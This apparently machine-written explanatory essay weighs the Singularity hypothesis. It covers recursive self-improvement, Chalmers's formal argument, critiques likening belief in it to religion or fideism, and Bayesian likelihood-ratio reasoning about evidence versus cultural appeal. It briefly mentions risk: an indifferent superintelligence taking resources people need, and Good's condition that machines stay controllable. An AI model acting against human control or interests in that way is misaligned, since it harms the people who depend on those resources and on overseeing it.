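# How to judge the idea of the Singularity: by evidence about intelligence or by its cultural appeal

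## What does the idea of the Singularity claim?

The technological Singularity is a conjectured break in human history that would follow the arrival of intelligence far greater than our own. Most versions of the conjecture start with engineers building a machine that is a better engineer than they are. That machine could then build a better one still, and its successor could do the same. This process, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, is called recursive self-improvement. It becomes an intelligence explosion when each generation of machines designs a better one, faster than the last. The expected result is superintelligence, an intellect that far surpasses the best humans in practically every field.

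The name comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which some quantity grows without limit, as density does in theory at the centre of a black hole. Few people who apply the word to history mean it that literally, and its meaning varies a good deal from person to person. Critics who call the Singularity a religion, for example, are not always talking about the same thing as the AI executives who announced in 2026 that it had begun.

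### Where the versions come from

The earliest known use of the word in this sense is second-hand. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial article for the mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology and the way people live were changing ever faster. He wrote that this change appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. His account of the conversation is one sentence long and doesn't mention thinking machines. The remark he reported just before it concerns a different worry, that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science.

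The argument about machines came from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) argued that once a machine is good enough, people can set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" will follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the widely quoted version. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, human intelligence would fall far behind, and nobody would need to invent anything again. Later quotations often drop Good's condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good was also an advocate for such a machine, and opened the paper by declaring that human survival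 depends on building one early.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the term "Singularity" to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge held that any of these would bring history to a point where "our models must be discarded". He noted that von Neumann had apparently been thinking of ordinary progress, whereas he considered superhuman intellect the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he thought, the world would merely get more technical riches than it could absorb. He said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

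The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to its largest audience with a book whose opening chapter is *The Six Epochs* (2005). He describes the Singularity as a future period, not an event, in which technology changes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. He attributes this to a "law of accelerating returns", under which technology continues biological evolution and both grow exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor over each equal period. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about as much progress as 20,000 years at the rate of 2000. He also expects people to merge with their machines during this process. Kurzweil claims von Neumann as a forerunner who saw that progress is exponential, but Ulam's sentence does not include that claim.

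Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted these views into three schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which he had founded. He placed Kurzweil under accelerating change, Vinge under the event horizon (the boundary of the region around a black hole that light cannot escape), and Good and himself under the intelligence explosion. The strong forms of these views conflict, but the modest forms are broadly compatible. The modest forms hold that change leads to further change, that smarter minds would make the future stranger than new gadgets do, and that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop.

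Suppose someone forecasts the world of 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. On Vinge's strong view, nobody can make that forecast, because only a superhuman mind can know what superhuman minds will do. On Good's view, the forecast is far too low, because designers that think at the speed of transistors would make progress much faster than Moore's law predicts. Total unpredictability is a problem for Good's argument too, because it depends on the prediction that the machines would build better machines. Yudkowsky illustrates the event horizon with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you can predict only if you play at its level. That is true, but a spectator who can't predict any of its moves can still predict that it will win, so the example supports a weaker claim than total unpredictability.

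Kurzweil's version has its own difficulty, because an exponential curve has no break. He grants that growth rates stay finite and says that the changes will only "appear to rupture" history, at least to people who have not enhanced themselves. The position of the "knee," where he sees the curve turn explosive, depends on the scale of the graph. Vinge never kept the three ideas separate. He took his dates from the trend in hardware and his mechanism from Good, and added his own claim that we cannot foresee what comes after the Singularity.

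### Good's argument, premise by premise

The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument that one can check line by line. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for artificial intelligence at least as capable as an average human, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

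1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
4. So AI++ will arrive before too long, unless a defeater stops it.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. After Chalmers presented the argument in a talk, the philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2009) published a complaint that he had refused to define his three terms and had let "absent defeaters" cover anything that might get in the way. The published paper addresses both points. It defines the terms, and it does not count everything that would prevent a Singularity as a defeater, because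 doing so would make the conclusion nearly empty.

The conclusion follows from the three premises. All three are empirical, though the argument depends partly on definitions, and Chalmers is careful to specify where.

He gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it, meaning simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Both arguments depend on matters of fact, the first on whether the brain is entirely mechanical and the second on how much luck and time evolution needed.

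Premise 2 depends on whether AI will come from what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. If it does, AI+ follows more or less by definition. Machine learning looks extendible because researchers can improve the learning algorithm and run it for longer, but brain emulation doesn't, since copying a brain more accurately does not produce a more intelligent one.

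The argument depends most on premise 3, which rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This is not true by definition. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, the forty-ninth generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gain is 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5, halving each time, as in an example Chalmers gives of diminishing returns, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. The machines keep improving in both cases, but they reach superintelligence only in the first. Chalmers thinks proportionality is plausible on an intuitive measure of intelligence, and he points to how much more Turing could design than an average person could. However, this single example does not establish the rate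 at which gains shrink.

If computing speed doubles with every two years of the designers' working time, and the designers themselves run on the computers, the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years. Physics would stop the series somewhere, but even without a limit, faster thinking need not be better thinking. Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight.

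Chalmers says the argument for a Singularity works even if there is no single thing called intelligence for machines to have more of. It needs only an ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, and that goes along with other abilities people care about, such as doing science. Whether abilities go together in this way is another empirical question, since programming ability might increase greatly while wisdom hardly changes. He thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation, because people, or the machines themselves, may decide not to build the next generation.

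### What careful accounts share, and what films add

Although these accounts differ widely, Amnon Eden finds three features in every careful account of a Singularity by the middle of this century. He lists them in *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for a London think tank called the Sapience Project. The first is superintelligence, meaning minds so far above ours that IQ scores become meaningless. The second is acceleration, a rising rate of growth in some quantity. The third is discontinuity, a turning point past which we cannot foresee events. Eden, who also helped edit a peer-reviewed collection of essays for and against the Singularity, wrote the report to defend the legitimacy of the debate against people who mock it, so he had a reason to find common features.

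The order he finds is real but loose. The quantity that accelerates is intelligence for Good, computation per dollar for Kurzweil, and economic output for other authors. The discontinuity may last a few hours or several decades. Still, the list is useful because it shows what a person can accept without accepting a Singularity. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson expects acceleration and superintelligence but doubts the discontinuity, because he sees no reason to rank the coming step above earlier leaps in complexity, such as those that led to life and culture.

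Eden also distinguishes two scenarios that newspapers conflate. In one, software becomes superintelligent; in the other, people do, by merging biology with technology, which the literature calls intelligence amplification. He describes accounts of the machine scenario as often dystopian and accounts of the human one as usually utopian, but this pattern is weaker than the distinction itself. Chalmers lists a cure for all known diseases among the possible benefits of an explosion in machine intelligence. Vinge had hoped that amplifying human minds would be safer, but became unsure after a reviewer pointed out that it might create a "rather sinister elite". Kurzweil describes a future that is human in origin but mostly nonbiological, which has elements of both scenarios.

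In the film *Terminator*, a malevolent computer sends robots to hunt people down, and in *The Matrix*, machines farm human bodies for electricity. Eden complains that critics often attack these plots and believe they have answered the hypothesis. Nearly all careful authors reject the robot uprising and worry instead that machines would be indifferent to people. The Singularity Institute, as Yudkowsky's organisation was then known, said the danger was that AI systems might use scarce resources that people need to survive. This danger does not depend on the machines hating people or being conscious, and Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), who defend the possibility of an intelligence explosion, say outright that they do not assume machine consciousness. An argument that computers cannot feel, or would not resent us, therefore does not refute Good's reasoning.

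### Four claims that come as a bundle

Most accounts of the Singularity combine four claims: that technological progress accelerates, that superintelligence is possible, that self-improvement would lead to runaway growth in intelligence, and that the result would be salvation or doom. Almost any of these claims can be true while the others are false.

Progress could accelerate for centuries and then flatten out below the human level. Vinge described such a world, in which hardware becomes very powerful but nothing ever "wakes up". He thought it would be a golden age and also the end of progress. Superintelligence could be possible and yet arrive slowly, through generations of ordinary research in which each step takes more work than the one before. Self-improvement could run away even if progress in general had been sluggish, because Good's loop needs a capable enough machine, not a long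 period of accelerating progress before it. The one real dependence is that a runaway that reached superintelligence would prove superintelligence possible, though a runaway could also stop before reaching it.

Whether the outcome would be good or bad is a separate question. Good wrote in 1959 that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. Kurzweil calls the epoch he predicts "neither utopian nor dystopian", although a few paragraphs later he promises that we will be able to live as long as we want. Thorstad, a critic of the hypothesis, also leaves the outcome open when he states it, writing that our fate after the break would depend largely on how we interact with artificial agents.

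Evidence for one claim therefore does not support the next. A graph of chip speeds is evidence about acceleration, but not about whether a machine 10 per cent better than its maker will produce a successor with the same advantage. Similarly, a proof that superintelligence would be a catastrophe would not be evidence about whether it is possible.

### Evidence, appeal and the likelihood ratio

Direct evidence for an intelligence explosion would be an observation of the explosion itself, such as a laboratory's records of several generations of AI, each built by the one before, with each step taking less time than the last and bringing at least as large a gain. Indirect evidence concerns the possible causes of an explosion. For example, economists count how many more researchers it now takes to make the same improvement as a decade ago. Vinge expected to see automation reach higher and higher-level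 jobs if the Singularity was coming. If it was not, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complicated machines.

Cultural appeal is whatever makes an idea attractive or repellent apart from evidence that it is true, such as hope, fear, a good story, status, money, or a likeness to religion. People are responding to cultural appeal when they believe Kurzweil because they do not want to die, or reject the Singularity because its believers embarrass them.

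The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which states how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if the claim is false:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

If an observation has an 80 per cent chance of turning up when the claim is true and a 20 per cent chance when it is false, the ratio of the two chances is 4. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. Someone who gave the claim a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to odds of 4 to 9, which is about 31 per cent. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. Vinge's sign about jobs is weak evidence by this measure. Automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs if a Singularity were coming, but it would very probably do so too if AI were merely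 a useful technology that kept improving, so the ratio is not far above 1.

Good reasoned about evidence in this way, which statisticians call Bayesian. According to Gizmodo, he gave even the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from new data if any arose. Odds of zero stay at zero whatever ratio multiplies them, and evidence likewise cannot change the view of a person who is already certain that the Singularity will come.

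## Why do critics call belief in the Singularity a religion?

People have compared the Singularity to religion for decades, often as a joke. The best-known version, "the rapture of the nerds", became the title of a 2012 comic novel by Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross. In some evangelical Protestant teaching, Christ takes the faithful up to heaven in the Rapture, and the joke is that programmers expect a computer to do the same for them. Others mean the comparison seriously. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, recalls that in the mid-1990s he thought he had discovered the idea himself, then found "a whole cult" growing around it and stayed away from it. More recently, the science writer Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025) describes both the Singularity and plans to settle space as promises of salvation through technology that the science does not support.

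Remarks like these usually combine two charges: that the idea resembles religion because it promises eternal life in a transformed world, and that believers hold it on faith, without adequate grounds. Neither charge implies the other. A cataract surgeon's promise to make blind people see resembles a miracle from the Gospels, but there is excellent evidence for it. A tip about tomorrow's share price doesn't resemble religion, yet there may be no evidence for it.

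### "Apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has argued for the likeness in detail. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) compares popular-science books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. Apocalypses are texts that reveal how God will end the present world and replace it with a better one. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) lists four features that the modern books share with these ancient texts.

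**Dualism.** The ancient authors divided the world between God and the forces of evil. Moravec and Kurzweil divide it between mind and body, machine and biology, software and hardware, and value the first of each pair. Moravec wrote that the essence of a person is a pattern and a process, and the rest is "mere jelly".

**Alienation.** The ancient authors felt out of place in a world where good people suffer, and Moravec and Kurzweil feel the same way about living in bodies that learn slowly, forget quickly and die within a few decades. Moravec thinks the worst thing about a death is the waste of knowledge and function.

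**A new world.** Cyberspace takes the place of God's kingdom and spreads until most of the universe is thinking. Moravec calls this the "Mind Fire", and Kurzweil says that the universe will wake up. The timetable is also similar. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the New Jerusalem replaces it. Moravec expects that machines will first give people an easy life on Earth, which Geraci compares to the Garden of Eden, and that people will later leave biology behind.

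The righteous were to receive new, glorified bodies like those of angels. Moravec and Kurzweil expect people to upload their minds by copying them into machines. Kurzweil adds that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine". Both also expect future minds to bring back the dead by simulating them.

The most striking of these parallels is bringing back the dead, because nothing in the engineering requires it. The parallel with dualism is weaker, since a moral struggle between good and evil has little in common with the distinction programmers make every day between software and hardware. The parallel with alienation is also weak, because many people who have never read an apocalyptic text don't want to die.

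Geraci also claims that these beliefs result from the influence of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic ideas on Western culture. His evidence is partly a comparison with Japan. Shinto, the indigenous Japanese religion, finds spiritual power in both natural and manufactured objects, and in the early days of industrial robotics Shinto priests often performed rituals when factories installed robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. In these examples, robots are part of the sacred order of the present world rather than a way out of it. This roughly fits the idea that religious background shapes what people hope for from machines, but it is a single comparison, and Geraci himself says that the work on Japan needs considerably more data.

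Accounts of the Singularity usually combine four claims, and the likeness to religion mostly concerns the last, the promise of salvation or doom. The themes of dualism, alienation and new bodies lead to uploading and the hope of living forever, but Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on either. The writers Geraci discusses do not all agree about uploading. The engineer Kevin Warwick, for example, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

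The likeness does extend to acceleration in one respect. In the ancient texts the end comes because God has ordained it, and Kurzweil similarly uses his law of accelerating returns to show that the Singularity is inevitable. Chalmers offers no such guarantee, since he expects a Singularity only if no defeater intervenes. Geraci does not try to settle whether the predictions are true. He thinks they deserve attention because they influence public debate and research funding, "whether or not they are plausible".

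### Life after death as software

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot also finds a religion in these books, but she then asks whether its promises make sense. In *Software Immortals*, Proudfoot (2012) uses the term "techno-supernaturalism" for the belief that future AI will make people immortal as software. Some of the parallels she draws with religion are very close. Kurzweil compares the Singularity to the sun, which is hard to look at directly, and St Anselm wrote much the same about the light in which God dwells. The physicist Frank Tipler interprets St Paul's "spiritual body" as a simulated body and considers Paul's description completely accurate. The twelfth-century rabbi Moses Maimonides taught that nobody on Earth can comprehend the bliss of the world to come, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a posthuman joy that we "cannot fathom", though he does so in an imaginary letter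 from the future, where some poetic language is to be expected.

Her main argument concerns personal identity. Moravec, Kurzweil and Tipler all hold that a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever the pattern does, whether in a brain or in a computer. Suppose that Anna dies and technicians then run two copies of her pattern, one on a network and one in a robot on a distant planet. If the pattern is what matters, Anna is the same person as each copy, so the two copies are the same person as each other, even though they are in different places and having different experiences. If we avoid this by denying that either copy is Anna, then a single copy would not have been Anna either, because nothing about that copy changes when technicians make another one elsewhere. A rule against running more than one copy at a time doesn't solve this logical problem, because it only prevents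 the situation in practice.

Upgrades cause a similar difficulty. If Anna is a pattern, then changing the pattern replaces her with somebody else. Tipler answers that the old and new patterns need only be sufficiently close. But a long series of small changes can produce a pattern that isn't close to the original, and then Anna both is and is not the person at the end. Proudfoot considers avoiding this contradiction with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to some degree between 0 and 1. "Anna is the first copy" might then be true to degree 0.5. This removes the contradiction, but it is not clear what half-true identity means, and few people would regard it as survival.

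The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen replied to her in the same volume. He agrees about the likeness and thinks that religion directly inspired the technological version, but he calls the logic "nitpicking" because personal identity is vague in ordinary life too. Nearly every atom and belief in him has changed since he was a child, and only continuity makes him the same person. A simulation started decades after a death lacks that continuity, as well as the person's body and surroundings. He therefore rejects resurrection by computer but not technological immortality, because he thinks a person could in principle survive if electronics replaced the parts of the body one at a time.

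Proudfoot's strongest evidence of faith concerns Kurzweil, who concedes that a copy of him made while he was alive would not be him. That contradicts the view that he is a pattern, yet he writes that his personal philosophy "remains based on patternism". Proudfoot compares this to Voltaire's definition of faith as believing what appears to our understanding to be false. She also sees only faith behind the assumption that superintelligent machines would want to resurrect us, since they might care as little about people as we do about millipedes.

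These objections count against survival as software, but she notes that they do not falsify the Singularity hypothesis. A machine could design a better machine even if no human ever outlived their body.

### The movement, and how believers answer

People who expect the Singularity and try to prepare for it or bring it about are often called Singularitarians. Their movement overlaps with transhumanism, the wider belief that people can and should use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. Geraci documents the movement's growth up to 2010. Kurzweil helped start Singularity University on a NASA site in California, with money from Google. The university used his books as textbooks and drew more than 1,200 applicants for 40 places in its first graduate programme. In Geraci's survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one of the books he classes as Apocalyptic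 AI.

People can read a book without believing it. Many people at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, told Geraci that they had never discussed these ideas. When the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the Singularity in 2008, most of its contributors thought that a computer equal to the brain was centuries away at the earliest. A year later, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel on the long-term future of the field. AAAI's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* states that some members thought the sense of urgency came from non-experts, and cites Kurzweil's book and the film of it as examples. The movement was therefore largely separate from the research at that time. The separation is less obvious now that the heads of AI companies make similar announcements.

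Whether transhumanism is a religion depends on the definition of religion. Geraci uses the historian David Chidester's definition, that religion is the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanism easily fits this definition, but so would many arguments about animal rights or gene editing. Most transhumanist groups describe themselves as philosophical or scientific.

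Secular believers in the Singularity disagree about the comparison with religion. Kurzweil contrasts his view with "traditional" religion, which he accuses of making excuses for death, but he also calls the move beyond biology "an essentially spiritual undertaking". William Sims Bainbridge, who directed research programmes at the US National Science Foundation, welcomes direct competition with religion, arguing that technology will make it obsolete by delivering real rewards where religion offers only psychological compensation.

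A religious believer may even welcome the likeness. Tipler holds that physics supports the resurrection that Christianity promises, and says he reaches this conclusion without appealing to faith. Heylighen, who describes him as a devout Catholic, suspects that the faith came first. Theologians are divided. Geraci and Robinson recount that Anne Foerst saw religious advantages in building relationships with intelligent machines, whereas Noreen Herzfeld found the promises of posthuman life at odds with most of what Christianity means by transcendence.

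### The charge of fideism

Fideism is the view that one may or should believe something without evidence or proof. Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello (2012), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, accuse believers of exactly this. They do not claim that the Singularity is supernatural. Their comparison with the miracles of Christianity concerns only the kind of event, one that is weighty, unseen and far from the present in time. By the Singularity they mean the arrival of machines vastly more intelligent than people within a century. They allow three possible bases for believing in such an event:

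- Rationalism requires a formally valid deductive argument whose premises are each at least probable.
- Empiricism requires direct perception of the event or being in question, perhaps extended by a valid deduction.
- Fideism holds that one ought to believe despite having little or no evidence.

They grade the premises on a scale borrowed from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. A proposition is counterbalanced when a rational person would bet neither for it nor against it. The higher grades are, in ascending order, probable, beyond reasonable doubt, evident and certain. The three of them are strict rationalists who think a person should believe in an event of this kind only if it is proved from premises that are certain, but they also test the Singularity against the weaker standards.

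The argument then rules out perception as a basis for the belief, because nobody has perceived a superintelligence. The believer therefore needs a deductive argument, and the best one available is that of Good and Chalmers. Whether the belief is justified then depends on that argument's premises, and most of the discussion concerns the first, that people will build human-level AI.

To show that this premise is not certain, Bringsjord and colleagues describe a consistent scenario in which it is false. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and there are problems that no Turing machine can solve. Suppose that human minds can solve some of them, but that artificial minds and the process of building them are limited to what a Turing machine can do. Then AI never reaches the human level. They add that nobody has refuted this picture of the mind beyond reasonable doubt,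 so the premise isn't beyond reasonable doubt either. The premise also isn't evident, because we perceive nothing that shows human-level AI is on its way.

They reject the remaining option, "probable", by pointing out that people have worked on formal reasoning since Aristotle and that computers in 2012 still could not program as well as a mediocre novice. They admit that this "isn't much of an argument" and offer a more principled one, which is that anyone who says machines will surpass human intelligence should be able to state how the machines will differ from people in what they can compute. They found no such account in the literature and conclude that believers are fideists.

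This last demand is too strong. Given enough time and paper, a patient clerk can follow any program that a computer can run. If intelligence depends only on which functions someone can compute, the clerk and Einstein are equally intelligent, unless one of them exceeds the Turing limit. In his printed reply, Vinge agreed that it would be absurd to call the software of 2012 superintelligent just because it ran very fast. But he said that a machine that could pass for human in conversation, running at many times human speed, would be what he calls "weak superhumanity". That is a definite goal, even if he expects superhuman intelligence to involve much more.

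The futurist Michael Anissimov also replied, attacking the idea that minds can do more than Turing machines. According to Anissimov, most cognitive scientists regard intelligence as a collection of algorithms, and a Turing machine can run any algorithm. He sees the contrary view as human exceptionalism, the same impulse that once led people to set themselves apart from the animal kingdom. His reply weakens the claim about reasonable doubt, which requires the scenario to be a serious possibility, but it doesn't affect the claim about certainty, which requires only a consistent scenario, however unlikely.

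The word "fideist" is also inaccurate for many of the people it is supposed to describe. Kierkegaard, the standard example, recommended believing what he knew to be absurd, whereas Kurzweil publishes graphs to support his conclusion. If the graphs don't support it, he has made a mistake about the evidence rather than decided to do without it. Bringsjord and colleagues do say that their own conclusion doesn't imply that the Singularity won't happen, since people can believe a truth for no good reason.

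### Is there room for probability?

Most evidence about the future only makes an event more or less likely. The scheme of three bases admits such evidence only as support for probable premises in a deductive argument. Direct perception cannot support a belief about the future, because nobody can perceive an event that hasn't happened yet. A geologist who expects a major earthquake in California this century cannot prove that it will come, but she isn't relying on faith. Under the scheme, she is a weak rationalist, provided that she arranges her reasons as a valid argument with probable premises.

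The trouble is that probable premises do not guarantee a probable conclusion. Give each of Chalmers's three premises a probability of 0.7, the second and third on the condition that the earlier steps have happened. The probability that the whole chain happens is then

$$0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.343$$

The scheme permits belief in the conclusion because each premise is more likely than not, even though the argument makes the conclusion only about 34 per cent likely. Bringsjord and colleagues appeal to the principle that an argument is as strong as its weakest link, but an argument with several uncertain steps is usually weaker than its weakest step.

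The scheme can also be too strict. Suppose that there are two independent routes to human-level AI, machine learning and brain emulation, and that each has an even chance of working. The probability that at least one works is

$$1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$$

Each route depends on a counterbalanced premise, so a person who offers two arguments, one for each route, counts as a fideist about human-level AI. If the same person combines them into the single premise that at least one route will work, that premise is probable and the charge no longer applies. A sound test of belief should not depend on how someone arranges the same evidence. The scheme also has no place for a person who gives the Singularity a 20 per cent chance and thinks that this justifies some precautions.

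Vinge objected on similar grounds. He wrote that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics, and that planners facing an uncertain technology do better to work out several scenarios and watch for signs of which one is coming true. He accepted that some of the people involved would be "somewhat fideistic" and thought this was fine, because entrepreneurs without such faith would fail less often but also invent less. That is a reason to want optimists in a laboratory, but not to believe their forecasts.

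### The toddler test

Part of the case against believers was that machines could not do things people find easy. In the 2011 abstract *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord wrote that a sharp toddler "makes a mockery" of any machine that attempts conversation. They counted this as evidence against the Singularity and concluded that nobody should take the belief seriously except as "a religious view of the lowest order". The 2012 chapter of the same title is milder but repeats the observation. It adds that no computer could take the mathematical description of a function and write a program to compute it, even for functions as simple as those in an introductory programming class.

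Neither observation holds in 2026. Chatbots discuss law, cookery or quantum mechanics in fluent prose, which no toddler can do, and they write introductory programming exercises in seconds. Read literally, the programming challenge is impossible for people as well as machines, because it covers every function and some functions have no program. Toddlers still learn to talk from far fewer words than a chatbot needs, but the abstract did not make that comparison.

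This reversal should change the mind of anyone who accepted the original argument. If an observation would lower the probability of a claim, then its failure to appear must raise it, because the probability beforehand is an average of the two possible results:

$$P(S) = P(S \mid E)\,P(E) + P(S \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)$$

Here S is the Singularity, and E is the observation that toddlers still talk better than machines in 2026. Someone in 2011 might have given S a 10 per cent chance, thought E as likely as not, and expected to drop to 8 per cent on seeing it. E turned out to be false, so to be consistent that person must now rise to 12 per cent. The figures are invented, but anyone who would have lowered their estimate on seeing E must raise it on seeing the opposite. The increase may well be small, since fluent conversation bears mainly on whether people can build human-level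 AI and is weak evidence about whether such a machine would set off an intelligence explosion.

Vinge had complained in his reply that people call a milestone trivial only after machines have passed it. Bringsjord and colleagues came close to dismissing one in advance when they wrote that they expected computers to coordinate every vehicle on the planet in real time soon, but considered such machines "just fast processors".

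## Does an idea's appeal tell us anything about its truth?

If Geraci is right that apocalyptic religion helped make the Singularity attractive to engineers, that does not settle whether a machine can design a better machine. Accepting or rejecting a claim only because of where the belief came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Dreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but chemists later confirmed the ring by measuring the molecule.

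The fallacy can lead people to accept the Singularity as well as to reject it. Someone who accepts the idea because it was thrilling in a novel makes the same mistake as someone who rejects it because it resembles the Rapture.

### When origins matter

People learn most of what they know about AI from others, and anyone who relies on another person's belief needs to know how that person came to hold it. Suppose your only reason to think a room is at 20 degrees is that a thermometer says so, and you then discover that its needle is stuck. You no longer have a reason to think the room is at 20 degrees, because the needle would have pointed to 20 whatever the temperature. But you haven't learned that the room is at some other temperature.

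Philosophers call this kind of criticism debunking. If people would be just as likely to believe in the Singularity whether or not it were coming, the likelihood ratio for their belief is 1. Their belief is then no evidence either way, and the claim goes back to its prior probability, the one it had before anyone counted the believers. Their belief would count against the claim only if it were more common when the claim is false than when it is true. Promises of high returns without risk, for example, come more often from swindlers than from honest fund managers, so such a promise is evidence against the investment. But there is no obvious reason why people would hope for a Singularity more if it were not coming.

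Debunking can feel like refutation because it does lower your estimate of the probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you gave the Singularity a 10 per cent chance, then took its many believers as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 and moved to 25 per cent. If you now learn that they would have believed it whether or not it was true, you return to 10 per cent. The 15-point drop only corrects your earlier mistake of counting their belief as evidence.

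An idea's origins also matter when they affect which evidence reaches us. An enthusiast might look at twenty trends in technology and publish the one that curves upward. The graph may be accurate, but he would probably have found one like it even if most progress were slow. A sceptic who collects only the failed forecasts of the 1960s creates the same problem. In both cases the remedy is to examine the evidence they left out, and their motives are only a reason to do so.

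None of this applies to an argument that anyone can check. Good wrote his reasoning down, and its premises would be just as strong or weak if a stranger had written them. For readers who find it hard to separate an argument from its author, Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, suggest judging a non-expert's prediction without knowing who made it. If that is impossible, they suggest imagining that it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, the investor Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, and seeing whether our opinion changes.

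### Crowds, clever people and jokes

An argument from popularity treats the number of believers as evidence. The argument is stronger if they reached the belief independently. If a thousand people had each studied the Singularity and come to the same conclusion, their agreement would be hard to explain unless they had noticed something real. If they had all got the idea from Kurzweil, their agreement would mostly show that he is persuasive.

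A different weakness of arguments from clever believers is that clever people are good at arguing for what they already hope is true. Armstrong and Sotala summarise research showing that experts judge better when a task repeats, when it breaks down into parts, and above all when they soon find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster learns within a day whether it rained. Someone who predicts human-level AI in thirty years gets no such quick feedback, and nobody has yet built such a machine. Armstrong and Sotala add that chief executives, historians, physicists and mathematicians are generally no more accurate about AI than anyone else, however eminent in their own fields.

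The same standard applies to people who dismiss the Singularity by laughing at it. "The rapture of the nerds" would be a good joke whether or not the Singularity was coming, so the joke is hardly evidence. People have laughed at true ideas, such as continental drift, as well as false ones, such as perpetual-motion machines, so believers can't treat ridicule as a sign that they're right.

Sceptics may also have motives for their view. They may dislike the people who believe in the Singularity, want human beings to remain special, or find it reassuring to think that life will go on much as before. If a person would reject any claim this strange, her rejection of this one is not evidence against it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubts that the Singularity is near, but he concedes in *The Singularity Is Far* that emotion and experience affect his perceptions as much as Kurzweil's. He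 concludes that everyone has a duty to try to reduce bias and to give reasons that others could refute.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Someone gives the Singularity a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and then considers the idea's wide appeal. She thinks the idea had a 60 per cent chance of becoming popular if it is true and a 50 per cent chance if it is false. The first figure is slightly higher because some people may like the idea after noticing real progress in computing. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 50, or 1.2.

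$$\frac{1}{9} \times 1.2 \approx 0.133, \qquad \frac{0.133}{1 + 0.133} \approx 12\%$$

Suppose she considers a measurement instead of the appeal, such as one showing that improvements to AI get easier to find as the systems improve. She gives this result a 50 per cent chance if the claim is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false, so the ratio is 5.

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 5 \approx 0.556, \qquad \frac{0.556}{1 + 0.556} \approx 36\%$$

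The appeal raises her estimate by about 2 percentage points, and the measurement raises it by about 26. How strongly anyone feels the appeal makes no difference to the calculation. If an idea is slightly more likely to be mocked when it is false, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9, ridicule lowers her estimate from 10 per cent to about 9.

The ratios for independent pieces of evidence multiply, so nine observations with a ratio of 1.2 each would together be slightly stronger evidence than the single measurement. Nine readers of the same book do not count as nine such observations, because their reactions are not independent.

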